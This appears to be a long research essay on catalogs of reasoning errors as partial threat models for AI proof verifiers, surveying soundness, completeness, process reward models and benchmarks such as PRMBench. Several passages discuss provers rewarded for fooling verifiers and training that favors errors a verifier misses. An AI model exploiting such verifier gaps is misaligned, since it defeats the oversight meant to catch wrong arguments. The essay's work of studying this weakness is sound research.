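# Catalogs of Reasoning Errors as Partial Threat Models for Verifiers

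## Provers, verifiers and catalogs of errors

A catalog of reasoning errors is a finite list of ways an argument can go wrong, each with a definition. Typical entries are a calculation mistake, an unjustified step, a premise that contains the conclusion, and a theorem applied where its conditions fail. AI researchers use these catalogs to build and test verifiers. A verifier is a person, model or program that reads an argument and accepts or rejects it, and a prover is a person or model that writes an argument meant to convince the verifier. A verifier that catches every type of error in a catalog is robust to those types, but how useful this is depends largely on which errors the catalog omits.

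### An olympiad proof and its judges

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for pre-university students, with six problems worth 7 points each. Contestants have to write proofs. A bare answer earns little because the contest demands rigorous argument without logical errors or missing conditions, as Chen (2026) writes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Chen reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored the full 42 points on the July 2026 problems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported the same score for its Claude Opus 5 and described how the grading worked.

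Anthropic had Opus 5 write four independent proofs for each problem, 24 in all, without tools. A model then wrote a grading rubric for each problem, and Anthropic's staff checked the rubrics against public solutions. Three other models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview) independently judged every proof against its rubric, and a proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it. Opus 5 is the prover here, and the panel with its unanimity rule is the verifier. The panel accepted all 24 proofs. Human experts then graded one proof per problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

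This is good evidence about Opus 5 but rather thin evidence about the panel. The experts confirmed six of the panel's verdicts, and only the panel checked the other 18 proofs. If all 24 proofs were correct, as seems likely, a verifier that accepted every proof without reading it would have produced the same result, and the exercise doesn't show how the panel would have judged a wrong proof.

### Soundness and completeness

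For a verifier, completeness means accepting correct arguments and soundness means rejecting wrong ones. The olympiad panel showed some completeness, but its soundness was largely untested.

The terms "complete" and "sound" come from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that the answer to a question is "yes". Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the standard definitions in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of "yes" when the correct answer is "yes". It is sound if no prover can trick it into "yes" when the correct answer is "no". Soundness is much harder to establish by testing because it covers all provers, including those that nobody has built yet, whereas completeness requires only one cooperative prover.

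A grader of written proofs also has a stricter job than the verifier in these definitions. If a theorem is true but its proof is invalid, the verifier of Anil and colleagues is right to answer "yes", while an olympiad grader who accepts the proof has made a mistake. Soundness for written arguments therefore has to cover the argument as well as its conclusion.

In practice, verifiers reject some valid proofs and accept some invalid ones, and reducing one kind of error can increase the other. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for writing and checking advanced proofs, compares two models as verifiers. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones, while the smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Over-strict marking caused 98.9% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's wrongful rejections. A student waiting for a grade might prefer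 the lenient model, but the strict one is better for someone who plans to build on the proofs it accepts, even though some of those may still be invalid.

Anthropic's rule of unanimity makes the same tradeoff. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three model judges misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time and wrongly rejects a good proof 5% of the time. If the judges err independently, all three miss the error in 0.8% of cases, and the panel rejects about 14% of good proofs. But the gain in soundness depends on that independence. If the judges always miss the same instances, the panel misses the error 20% of the time, as a single judge would.

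### From verdicts to kinds of error

A verdict on a whole proof doesn't show where an error is. A step label marks whether one step of a written solution is correct. For example, a step that infers *a* − *c* < *b* − *d* from *a* < *b* and *c* < *d* is labeled "wrong", since 1 < 2 and 0 < 5, but 1 − 0 is not less than 2 − 5. People can label steps by hand, but *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as expensive. A process reward model is trained, usually on step labels, to score each step of a solution. It returns twelve scores for a twelve-step proof, and a reader who sees a low score at step seven knows to check that step.

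A step label of this sort records that a step is wrong without recording what kind of mistake it is. Catalogs add the kind. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, collected 200 proof problems from school and undergraduate mathematics, had ten models attempt them, and used a judge model to sort the mistakes into ten named types. An error type is a class of errors picked out by a test that a step or argument either meets or does not. "Circular reasoning", in their catalog, is the use of the desired conclusion, or a restatement of it, as a premise. A proof that differentiates a function known only to be continuous falls under "hidden assumption". "Wrong division" takes in a case analysis that treats a function as always positive, always zero or always negative and so forgets functions that change sign. (The definition also takes in cases that overlap, which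 seems harsh. Overlapping cases ruin a count but do no harm to most proofs.)

Some of these tests are more clear-cut than others. Anyone can check whether a case is missing once someone has pointed it out. "Vague argument", which Guo and colleagues define as relying on intuition, diagrams or the word "obvious" instead of rigorous justification, depends much more on the grader's judgment.

Their list ends with an eleventh entry, "Others", for any error that the ten types do not cover. Catch-all entries like this one or "does not follow" are residual categories. They make a catalog nominally exhaustive but give a verifier nothing specific to look for.

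One can measure what share of failures falls outside a catalog's named categories. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) sorts the failures of models that write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check. Its ten named categories, which include references to theorems that do not exist and proofs that stop with goals still open, cover all but 5.0% of the failures. That figure is for the models and problems tested, and it could be quite different for another prover.

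In Lean, moreover, the catalog has no part in the verdict. The checker rejects a faulty proof whether or not anybody has a name for the fault, and the categories only sort the rejects afterwards. Proofs in ordinary language have no such checker behind them, and there the catalog can become the verdict itself. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gives a clean example in its ParaStepVerifier, a system described in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) that goes through a solution one step at a time. Let *P* be the problem, *s<sub>i</sub>* the step under examination and *H*<sub>*i*−1</sub> the steps before it. For each of *m* error types, a detector *e<sub>j</sub>* returns 1 if type *j* is present in the step and 0 if it is absent. The verdict on the step is then

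$$V(s_i \mid P, H_{i-1}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \bigl(1 - e_j(P, H_{i-1}, s_i)\bigr).$$

The product equals 1, and the step passes, exactly when every detector returns 0. A solution passes when all its steps do. If the detectors are perfect, the verifier catches every error on the list, but it still accepts every step whose only error is of some type *m* + 1 outside the list. This requires no adversarial effort, because such a step counts as correct under the formula.

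In practice, a language model does the detecting, and it may well stretch a definition to catch a similar error or object to something that fits no definition. The formula therefore gives the worst case for errors that aren't on the list. How far real verifiers depart from it is an empirical question.

### The appeal of a list

Despite this weakness, people who build verifiers are fond of catalogs because they can't directly test the property they want, which is that the verifier rejects every wrong argument. A single wrongful acceptance shows that a verifier lacks this property, but no number of correct rejections can establish that it has it, because no test set contains every wrong argument.

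A tester can measure how well a verifier catches each of the eight types of error in a catalog. The tester takes proofs known to be correct, puts one error of a chosen type into each, and counts how many the verifier accepts. Repeating this for every type shows which ones the verifier needs more training on, and lets the tester compare this month's verifier with last month's.

The number eight is realistic. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a verifier model eight grounds for marking a proof incorrect:

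- a logical error anywhere in the proof
- a key claim without justification
- a fundamentally flawed strategy
- missing cases
- a wrong final answer
- a theorem whose hypotheses the proof does not check
- an estimate or bound without justification
- a proof of something other than what the problem asked

Several of these error types translate easily into tests. A tester can delete a case from a proof to produce a missing case, or delete the line that checks the hypotheses to produce unchecked hypotheses. "A logical error anywhere" is harder to turn into a test because it could cover nearly any fault. The same prompt also requires every step to be correct and justified, which amounts to soundness. Testing only the specific types would therefore measure only part of what the prompt requires.

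Results broken down by error type are also easy to over-interpret. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports a trained verifier's accuracy on 97 wrong proofs, which its researchers sorted by hand into three types. The trained model beat its untrained version on all three, which the paper calls "semi-quantitative evidence" that the verifier can identify diverse types of error. This is decent evidence about those three types, with about thirty proofs per type on average. It has little bearing on rare errors, because the researchers chose the types for how often they recurred.

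In *AdvancedMathBench*, nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that the two verifiers accepted had errors in two of the benchmark's four categories, reasoning and structure. A common type of error can account for most of the misses even when a verifier catches most instances of it, so this figure does not establish that the verifiers are worst at those two categories. A fair comparison requires the share of each type of error that the verifiers miss.

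### Robust against what?

Computer security normally qualifies claims of this kind with a threat model, which specifies the inputs an adversary may supply and therefore what a robustness claim covers. For example, a login page may be secure against a stranger who can guess ten passwords an hour. That is useful to know, but the claim doesn't cover a colleague who watches the user type.

Without such a statement, "this verifier is robust" is hard to interpret. If the claim covers all possible inputs, it is almost certainly false of any model that judges ordinary prose, since the model would accept some wrong argument. It may be true of the inputs somebody tried, but a reader cannot use it without knowing what those were.

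Kirchner and colleagues, who trained small verifiers against provers rewarded for fooling them, define soundness as rejecting every incorrect solution from any adversarial prover *of the same model family* as the helpful one. They reason that a verifier only has to withstand the class of models from which people will solicit answers. Since perfect soundness is unattainable even within that family, they settle in practice for robustness to a limited set of attacks, and they note that more comprehensive attacks come closer to measuring soundness. Their claim therefore does not extend to using such a verifier on proofs from a quite different model.

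A catalog instead limits the adversary by content: it may submit any wrong argument whose errors are of the named types. This is only a partial threat model, because it doesn't specify who the prover is, how many attempts it gets or how well it can hide a fault in a long argument. More seriously, it doesn't cover errors outside the list. A verifier that catches every error of eight listed types may still miss errors of a ninth, and nothing restricts a prover to the eight. If training rewards a prover for getting arguments accepted, it favors whatever faults the verifier misses, even if no one intends this.

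This worry matters because models now write many arguments that people rely on, including a good deal of new mathematics. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that 4% of the mathematics preprints posted to arXiv in April 2026 acknowledged any use of AI. By August, 25% did, and 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial part in the research itself. Human referees are slow and few, so model verifiers are an obvious way to share the work.

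Whether a catalog is a good enough basis for trusting a verifier depends on whether robustness to the cataloged errors carries over to others, and on whether any finite catalog can cover what a capable prover will write. A verifier trained to spot missing cases and unchecked hypotheses may have learned to follow an argument, in which case it should also catch errors that nobody cataloged. It may equally have learned what those particular errors tend to look like on the page. Carry-over is needed only for errors missing from the catalog, and if it is strong, those gaps matter little. The catalog is a poor basis for trust if the verifier catches only the cataloged errors and provers have shifted to making others.

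## What counts as a reasoning error

Before anyone can count how many errors of a given type a verifier catches, they have to decide which steps are errors of that type. Catalogs make this hard because they run together four different ways in which a step can be bad:

- The step may be a false statement, such as "91 is prime" (it equals 7 × 13).
- It may be an invalid inference, such as "*n*² is divisible by 4, so *n* is divisible by 4", which fails for *n* = 2. For *n* = 8 both statements are true, but the inference is no better.
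- It may be true but unjustified, such as "√2 + √3 is obviously irrational" in a proof that relies on this.
- It may be correct but useless. In a proof that *n*² + *n* is always even, the identity *n*² + *n* = (*n* + ½)² − ¼ is true and doesn't help.

A false statement, an invalid inference or a missing justification can leave a conclusion without support. A useless identity only wastes the reader's time, so a verifier that rejects a proof because of one becomes less complete and no more sound.

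A step label of "wrong" can cover all of these. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a collection of solutions with planted errors for testing process reward models, includes a solution that computes a product of four cosine terms. By step 7, the solution has correctly reduced the product to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). Steps 9 to 11 then state and correctly apply a formula for the *sum* of two sines, which is no use here. Step 12 is false because it uses sin(π/2) and cos(π/4) where it needs sin(π/4) and cos(π/8). Step 13 correctly simplifies the result of step 12, so its value is also wrong. Step 14 correctly notes that none of this helps with the product, and step 15 gives the answer as 1/8 without deriving it. The answer is correct because sin(3π/8) equals cos(π/8), which makes the product (½ sin(π/4))² = 1/8.

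The benchmark labels every step from 8 to 15 as wrong, so a model that accepts step 10 and rejects step 12 loses credit for step 10, even though its judgments match the mathematics fairly well.

### Calculation slips and misapplied lemmas

A calculation slip is a step that gives the wrong result for a named operation on given quantities, such as "5 × 6 = 10". A harder case is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both 6s. The method is invalid and gives the wrong answer on 26/64, for example, which it reduces to 2/4. Leaving aside trivial cases, it works for only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98). But 16/64 does equal 1/4, so the step is an invalid inference to a true statement rather than a calculation slip.

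One could widen the definition to include wrong procedures. "Computational error" in *AdvancedMathBench* allows this, since it covers any local operation that the prover performs incorrectly. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*. They reserve "calculator error" for wrong arithmetic and put wrong operations under "false rule", where cancelling digits would belong.

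The choice matters for testing. A verifier that redoes every calculation will catch all slips in the narrow sense but still accept cancelling the sixes in 16/64, because the result, 1/4, is correct. Checking the final answer won't help either, because the cancellation causes no later errors. If the solution shows only "16/64 = 1/4", the page contains no error, even if the prover cancelled the sixes to get it.

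A misapplied lemma is a step that draws a conclusion from a general result in a situation where at least one of the result's hypotheses fails. L'Hôpital's rule, a standard tool of calculus, replaces the limit of a quotient *f*/*g* with the limit of the quotient of derivatives *f*′/*g*′. Applied to (*x* + 1)/(*x* + 2) as *x* tends to 0, it gives

$$\lim_{x\to 0}\frac{(x+1)'}{(x+2)'}=\frac{1}{1}=1,$$

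whereas simply putting *x* = 0 shows that the limit is 1/2. Both derivatives are correct. Most of the rule's hypotheses hold as well: the functions are differentiable, the derivative of the denominator is never zero, and the new limit exists. What fails is the requirement that numerator and denominator both tend to 0 or both tend to infinity, because here they tend to 1 and 2. A verifier has to know the full list of hypotheses and check that particular one. Checking the algebra turns up nothing.

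A prover might also apply the rule to (*x*² − 1)/(*x* − 1) as *x* tends to 1 without noting that the numerator and denominator both tend to 0. Both do, and the result, 2, is correct. Whether this counts as a misapplied lemma depends on the catalog. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses Lean to help train verifiers of written proofs, has a class for lemmas whose hypotheses do not hold, so this step would pass. *AdvancedMathBench* counts a theorem as misapplied if the prover violates its prerequisites or fails to verify them, so the step would fail. This broader definition covers both invalid inferences and steps that are true but unjustified.

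In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) sorted by hand the mistakes that a Llama model made on 583 competition-style problems. They distinguish using a theorem whose prerequisites fail from substituting the wrong values when the prerequisites hold, such as putting *b* = 3 into the quadratic formula when *b* is −3. This distinction seems sensible, because a verifier needs to look up the theorem's prerequisites to find the first error but only needs to compare two numbers to find the second.

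### Circular arguments

An argument is circular if its premises include its conclusion or something that depends on its conclusion. The hard case again uses L'Hôpital's rule, here to prove that sin *x*/*x* tends to 1 as *x* tends to 0. The numerator and denominator both tend to 0, their derivatives are cos *x* and 1, and cos 0 is 1. Every hypothesis of the rule holds, and every line is true.

The trouble lies in how one knows that the derivative of sine is cosine. The usual proof starts from the definition of the derivative and the addition formula:

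$$\frac{\sin(x+h)-\sin x}{h}=\sin x\cdot\frac{\cos h-1}{h}+\cos x\cdot\frac{\sin h}{h}.$$

Showing that the right-hand side tends to cos *x* as *h* tends to 0 requires knowing that sin *h*/*h* tends to 1, which is the limit in question. The argument is circular, but part of the circular reasoning is in a proof that isn't on the page.

The argument isn't always circular, either. Weisbart (2020) notes in *Modernizing Archimedes’ Construction of π* that authors commonly define the trigonometric functions by power series or as solutions to differential equations. With the series definition, differentiating term by term gives the derivative of sine without using the limit, so the same few lines are a valid, if roundabout, proof. A verifier can't tell whether the argument is circular without knowing which definition of sine is being used, and a short solution to an exercise will rarely state it.

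Experienced authors also argue in circles. According to *Area Inside the Circle* (Siadat, 2017), calculus books still prove the formula for the area of a circle by circular reasoning. Slides for Siadat's talk *Area Inside a Circle* trace the links. The books compute the area with an integral whose solution needs the derivative of sine. That derivative needs the limit of sin θ/θ, which the books prove by bounding the area of a sector. Because textbooks present these links as separate results, a reader who checks one proof at a time will find nothing wrong.

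Circularity is a special case of the unjustified step, because a circular argument's premise lacks independent support. Its statements may all be true and its inferences valid, since *B* follows from *B*.

Song and colleagues use "circular logic" to describe a form of redundancy. If *A* → *B* is a correct chain of reasoning, their circular version is *A* → *C* → *A* → *B*. For example, a solution derives 2*x* = 6 from *x* = 3, concludes that *x* = 3, and then squares to get *x*² = 9. Removing this detour still leaves a proof of *B*, but removing the circle from an argument that is circular in the ordinary sense leaves *B* unproved.

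So a high score on this part of the benchmark is evidence that a model notices repetition, but little evidence that it would notice a proof that assumes its conclusion. The repetitive solution contains an earlier line that the model can match, and the L'Hôpital proof does not. Someone who compares catalogs by their headings would think the two types of error were the same.

### Unjustified steps and the standard of proof

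An unjustified step is a claim that the intended reader cannot derive from the preceding text using only inferences that the standard of proof lets the writer omit. Whether a step is unjustified therefore depends on the standard and the reader as well as the proof itself. For example, a proof in a first course on proofs must include an argument that √2 + √3 is irrational, while a research paper in number theory would normally omit it.

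Standards are difficult to write down. *AdvancedMathBench* tells provers that they may cite a theorem if it is well known, and suggests as a rule of thumb that it should have a Wikipedia page. It also gives a grade of zero for using any result from papers that high school or low-level bachelor courses would not teach. One of its problems asks for functions with poles of order 2 and 3 at a point of a curve of genus one. The usual proof cites the Riemann–Roch theorem, which relates the number of such functions to the genus. That theorem has a Wikipedia page but is well beyond a low-level bachelor course, so a conscientious grader could allow the citation or give the proof zero. The prompt for the benchmark's verifier doesn't include the rule, and only tells the verifier to require that each claim be "adequately justified" and to judge conservatively where a step is plausible but has a gap.

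A strict verifier given instructions like these will reject valid proofs for ordinary omissions. In one of the benchmark's examples, a verifier rejected a correct stability argument because it used a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Guo and colleagues found the same tendency in their judge model and attributed its disagreements with human graders to strictness rather than poor judgment. For instance, when a proof correctly used an unfamiliar, nontrivial theorem, the judge called the proof incomplete for not starting from first principles. Such a disagreement isn't a logical mistake on either side, because the judge and the graders applied different standards.

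The same benchmark's expert annotators separate fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a notation slip or a small missing justification. According to the annotation protocol, a recoverable error does not necessarily invalidate a proof, but a proof counts as fully correct only if it has no errors of either kind.

Under an explicit standard, a mathematically sound step can also count as an error. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to name the equations that justified each step of a proof, and they could apply equations only from left to right. OpenAI's o3-mini applied them in both directions in 32 of 200 proofs. Equality works both ways, so these steps are logically valid but break the task's rule. The paper has another error type for steps that can be justified, but not by the equations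 the model named.

A miss rate is the share of errors of a given type that a verifier accepts. The miss rate for unjustified steps means little unless the tester also reports the standard of proof, because more steps in the same proofs count as errors under a stricter standard.

### Patterns and verdicts

Even with a fixed standard, one flaw can fit several types. A sample proof in *AdvancedMathBench* is meant to show that, among closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that any shortest curve must be a circle and concludes that the circle is shortest, without proving that a shortest curve exists. (Similar reasoning would wrongly show that 1 is the largest positive integer, since any larger *n* has *n*² > *n* and so can't be the largest.) This flaw fits three separate types in the benchmark's own catalog: an unjustified assumption, an unjustified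 leap from a necessary condition to a sufficient one, and an incomplete argument that omits a key derivation.

Samineni and colleagues designed their categories to be mutually exclusive after finding that earlier lists overlapped, but they still had to make some odd choices. In one example, a solution correctly finds that Alice paid $54,000 for 3,600 acorns and gives the price of each as $15, without writing out the division. They tag this as "false rule" because that category also includes missing steps, though the solution contains no false rule. GPT-4o assigned these tags with 57.8% accuracy on a set with 25 responses for each of the four error types and 100 without errors. Always answering "no error" would score 50% on that set.

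Overlap between error types does little harm if the catalog only needs to cover every error. But it affects comparisons between types, because a verifier's miss rate for "incomplete argument" depends on which flaws the annotators labeled that way.

A more important difference is that some error types describe a pattern in the written solution, while others are verdicts on a step. With a pattern, the reader knows what to compare. For a sign error, the reader compares the sign of a term before and after it crosses the equals sign. For what Yoshida and colleagues call a transcription mistake, the reader compares the final answer with the value that the solution derived. "Does not follow" is a verdict, and the only way to check it is to work out whether the step follows, which is the verifier's whole job.

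Most catalogs mix patterns and verdicts. One earlier list that Samineni and colleagues cite contains both "solution too short", which one can check without knowing any mathematics, and "incorrect reasoning", which could cover nearly any error. *LeanPRM* combines a pattern and a verdict in a single class, for inequality bounds that have the wrong direction or lack justification. Of the four standard types, the unjustified step is a verdict, and the calculation slip is closest to a pattern, since one can redo the operation. A misapplied lemma becomes a pattern once the reader has the list of hypotheses. Circularity is a pattern when the conclusion appears among the written premises, but not when the argument relies on a textbook result whose proof depends on the conclusion.

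This difference determines how useful a catalog is. A verifier can use a list of patterns to decide where to look, and robustness to that list is a clear but narrow claim. Adding "does not follow" makes the list cover every invalid inference, but a verifier that catches every instance of that type would reject every invalid inference without the rest of the list. In the ParaStepVerifier formula, a perfect detector for "does not follow" would make the detectors for particular kinds of invalid inference redundant, but nobody knows how to build such a detector for ordinary prose.

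Patterns and verdicts can both be useful in a prompt. Yoshida and colleagues turned their most frequent error classes into five questions for a model to consider as it solves a problem. These include whether it has verified the prerequisites of the theorems it uses and whether it is clear why each operation is valid. The prompt improved results in three model families. Because it included all five questions at once, it is unclear whether the gain came from the specific checks or from the general reminder to be careful.

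Test results reported by verdict type are easy to overgeneralize. If a tester creates steps that "do not follow" by reversing implications and deleting hypotheses, and the verifier catches 98% of them, that rate applies only to those two patterns, although the heading covers many more.

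## Catalogs drawn from step-labeled mathematics

Lists of error types are older than large collections of labeled steps, and the two were at first largely unrelated. Samineni and colleagues compare three of the older lists. Google researchers used nine categories for their Minerva model in 2022, including "incorrect calculation", "repeats question" and "other mistakes". A paper from the same year on chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, used five, and a 2024 paper used nine. These lists suit school word problems. All three include calculation errors, but none has an entry for a missing case, a circular argument or a theorem applied where its hypotheses fail. An annotator who found one of these errors would have had to label it something like "incorrect reasoning".

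ROSCOE, a suite of metrics that Golovneva and colleagues published in 2022, applied a typed scheme to step-by-step reasoning. It relies on semantic comparison, which measures how close reasoning is in meaning to other text, such as a reference solution. The weakness, as Song and colleagues note, is that labeled solutions can't be assumed to cover every valid route to an answer. A correct but unusual step may therefore get a low score.

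### Steps marked right or wrong

OpenAI researchers released PRM800K, an influential collection of step labels, in 2023. People marked each step in solutions to mathematics problems as good, neutral or bad, but did not record what kind of mistake a bad step contained. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) report that annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time, and infer that up to 25% of the final labels may be wrong. This bound is loose because 75% was the minimum for joining, and many annotators presumably did better.

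Other researchers have often merged "neutral" into "good" when training on these labels. Pisano and Navigli instead kept all three as grades and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict them. It scored 60.6 on ProcessBench, a later test of error-finding, against 56.5 for a model trained on the merged labels. The form of the training objective also changed, so it is hard to say which change helped.

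Hand labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically. It cuts a solution off after each step, has a model complete it several times, and scores the step by the share of completions that reach the correct answer. The score measures how useful a step is, so a false step can score high if the model usually recovers from it. The score also doesn't identify the type of error.

ProcessBench followed in late 2024, with 3,400 solutions to problems that range from grade school to olympiad level. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared the solution free of errors, and a verifier has to give the same verdict. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also stops labeling at the first error, and explains that once a later step uses a false result, it becomes hard to say whether that step is itself flawed. Step 13 of the cosine solution discussed earlier is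 an example, since it correctly simplifies a wrong value. Labels of this kind don't record a second, unrelated error in the same solution, so any count of error types based on them includes only first errors.

If a verifier finds the first error in a share *a* of the flawed solutions and passes a share *b* of the flawless ones, its ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

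On ProcessBench, one model trained on PRM800K found the first error in 35.7% of flawed olympiad solutions and passed 87.3% of flawless ones, for a score of 50.7. A verifier that accepts everything scores zero. Sun and colleagues report 83.4 for Gemini-3.8-flash across the whole benchmark. ProcessBench doesn't label errors by type, so Gemini's score doesn't show which kinds it still misses.

### PRMBench

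Song and colleagues added error types to the step labels in PRMBench, the benchmark that contains the cosine solution. It has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K into wrong ones, with a separate prompt for each class of error. These errors are injected, meaning that someone put them into a correct argument on purpose. A natural error is one a prover made while trying to solve the problem.

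The nine classes fall into three groups:

- **Simplicity** covers redundant steps and "circular logic", which here means a detour that returns to an earlier step.
- **Soundness** covers steps that contradict established facts, steps that contradict other steps, statements borrowed from a domain where they hold and used where they don't, and false statements made with great confidence.
- **Sensitivity** covers missing conditions or premises, statements altered so slightly that they still look right, and sets of different correct solutions to one problem.

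The 165 items in the class of multiple correct solutions contain no errors and test completeness, so the benchmark has eight error types, with 750 to 758 items each. These types also overlap. By the benchmark's own definitions, borrowed statements and overconfident ones are special cases of contradicting established facts, and a slightly altered statement is usually a false one that is harder to spot. Several of the types therefore differ mainly in how a falsehood is presented.

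A program removed rewritten solutions that had the wrong structure. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent then checked 10% of the items. They judged over 98% of the modified solutions different from the original and over 92% correct, meaning that the solution was plausible but wrong and its error suited its class. If the sample is representative, up to about 500 items in the full benchmark could fail to meet this standard. That is tolerable for ranking verifiers, but it makes differences of a point or two between classes hard to interpret.

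The benchmark's score averages two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct steps and one for finding wrong ones. Each F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that are flagged. The same definitions apply to correct steps. Random guessing scores 50. The table gives scores for people, two general-purpose models and a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The last column gives that process reward model's scores after the further training described in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026).

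| Class | People | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | GPT-4o | Qwen PRM-7B | Qwen PRM-7B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 80.2 | 68.5 | 57.0 | 49.0 | 52.5 |
| Circular logic | 81.7 | 63.8 | 62.4 | 55.1 | 63.2 |
| Contradicts facts | 84.8 | 72.9 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| Contradicts another step | 85.0 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 67.2 |
| Wrong domain | 81.3 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Overconfident falsehood | 86.1 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 78.5 | 75.0 |
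| Missing prerequisite | 81.6 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Subtle alteration | 82.1 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| Multiple correct solutions | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| **Overall** | **83.8** | **68.8** | **66.8** | **65.5** | **67.3** |

The three original systems are within about three points of one another overall, but they struggle with different classes of error. The process reward model is at chance on redundancy but scores higher than the other two on overconfident falsehoods. Missing prerequisites are hard for the systems but not for people, and none of the 25 systems that Song and colleagues tested scored above 63.3 on that class.

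Redundant steps and the benchmark's kind of circularity leave a proof valid, but a missing prerequisite can leave its conclusion unsupported. The process reward model's 57.6 is therefore more worrying than the 49.0 for someone who wants to rely on accepted proofs.

The process reward model's overall score of 65.5 also combines very different results for correct and wrong steps. Pisano and Navigli report an F1 of 91.5 for correct steps and only 39.4 for wrong ones. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B is an extreme case, recognizing 95% of correct steps but only 13% of wrong ones. It scores 99.8 on the class of multiple correct solutions, above the human 96.2, because accepting nearly everything is the right policy there.

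Some differences between classes may have little to do with the type of error. The first wrong step is, on average, step 4.9 in the circular class and step 11.4 in the overconfident class. Song and colleagues found that process reward models were better at detecting errors that came later in a solution, while the performance of proprietary general-purpose models stayed steady. The Qwen model's 23-point gap between these two classes could therefore partly reflect where the errors occur. The human scores have a different problem, because the figure for each class comes from a single person. Three volunteers each took three classes and covered 50 items from each.

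A verifier's score on an error type also depends on the subject of the text. Song and colleagues used a similar method to build a version of the benchmark for science. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model scored higher in biology than in mathematics on missing prerequisites (75.5 versus 60.3), but lower on circular logic (50.6 versus 58.8).

More recent results show modest overall gains. The retraining in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* raised the overall score by 1.8 points, but it raised the score on circular logic by about eight points and lowered the score on overconfident falsehoods by 3.5. Pisano and Navigli trained the same Qwen model further on planning puzzles and reached 67.5. The F1 for wrong steps, the part of the score that matters for soundness, rose from 39.4 to 44.2, which is real progress, though from a low base.

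It is less clear what a good score is worth in use. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models choose the best of eight solutions to each problem and found almost no relation between success at this and PRMBench scores (a rank correlation of −0.05). Math-Shepherd's model, which scores a dismal 47.0 on PRMBench, picked slightly better than Qwen's. I would not read much into this as a criticism of the benchmark, because

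 picking a solution with the right final answer is a different job from finding wrong steps, and all seven models were within 2.4 points of one another at it.

### Catalogs of natural errors

LSR-Ben, by Sun and colleagues, classifies naturally occurring errors in science and logic. It contains 3,595 solutions from 15 models, and annotators labeled the first wrong step as one of five types. A "knowledge-based" error introduces false outside knowledge, while a "factual" error contradicts information in the problem. "Computational" errors are miscalculations, "logical" errors are conclusions that don't follow, and "others" covers the rest.

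Logical errors make up 65.1% of the total, but the mix varies widely by subject. Computational errors make up 46.5% of the errors in chemistry and are absent from four of the five kinds of logic problem. Errors labeled "others" make up 4.6% of the total and 19.9% of the errors in biology. A catalog's coverage is the share of errors, from a stated source, that fall under a named type, so the four named types cover about 95% of errors in the whole collection and 80% in biology.

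Sun and colleagues also report miss rates by error type. With extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 missed 43.2% of computational errors and 18.1% of errors overall, while Gemini-3.8-flash missed 24.4% overall. False alarms can make a verifier's miss rates look better than they are. In 41.7% of flawed solutions, GPT-5.5 objected to a correct step before the real error, and these cases don't count as misses. Among the solutions where it got as far as the error, it missed 31% of errors overall, about the same as Gemini's 32%, and 66% of computational errors.

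Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, made their catalog to see how small models still failed after training with their new method. They sampled 16 attempts at each problem from a US mathematics contest and labeled the first wrong step in each failed attempt. Their types follow the stages of solving a problem: misreading the prompt, setting up the wrong mathematical model, ignoring a constraint, using the wrong concept, reasoning badly, miscalculating, and presenting the answer in the wrong format. An eighth label, "other", covers the remaining errors.

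Labeling only failed attempts leaves out bad arguments for correct answers. One of the paper's examples asks for the largest imaginary part of a complex number *z* = *x* + *yi* with |1 + *z* + *z*²| = 4. A model tries *x* = −½ because this might simplify the expression, finds *y* = √19/2, and declares this the maximum. The answer is correct, and Yari and Koto present the attempt as a success. But the model never shows that no other value of *x* gives a larger *y*. (None does, because (*z* + ½)² + ¾ has absolute value 4, so |*z* + ½|², and therefore *y*², is at most 19/4.) An olympiad grader would call this step unjustified, but the paper's error count omits it.

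### Where the catalogs differ

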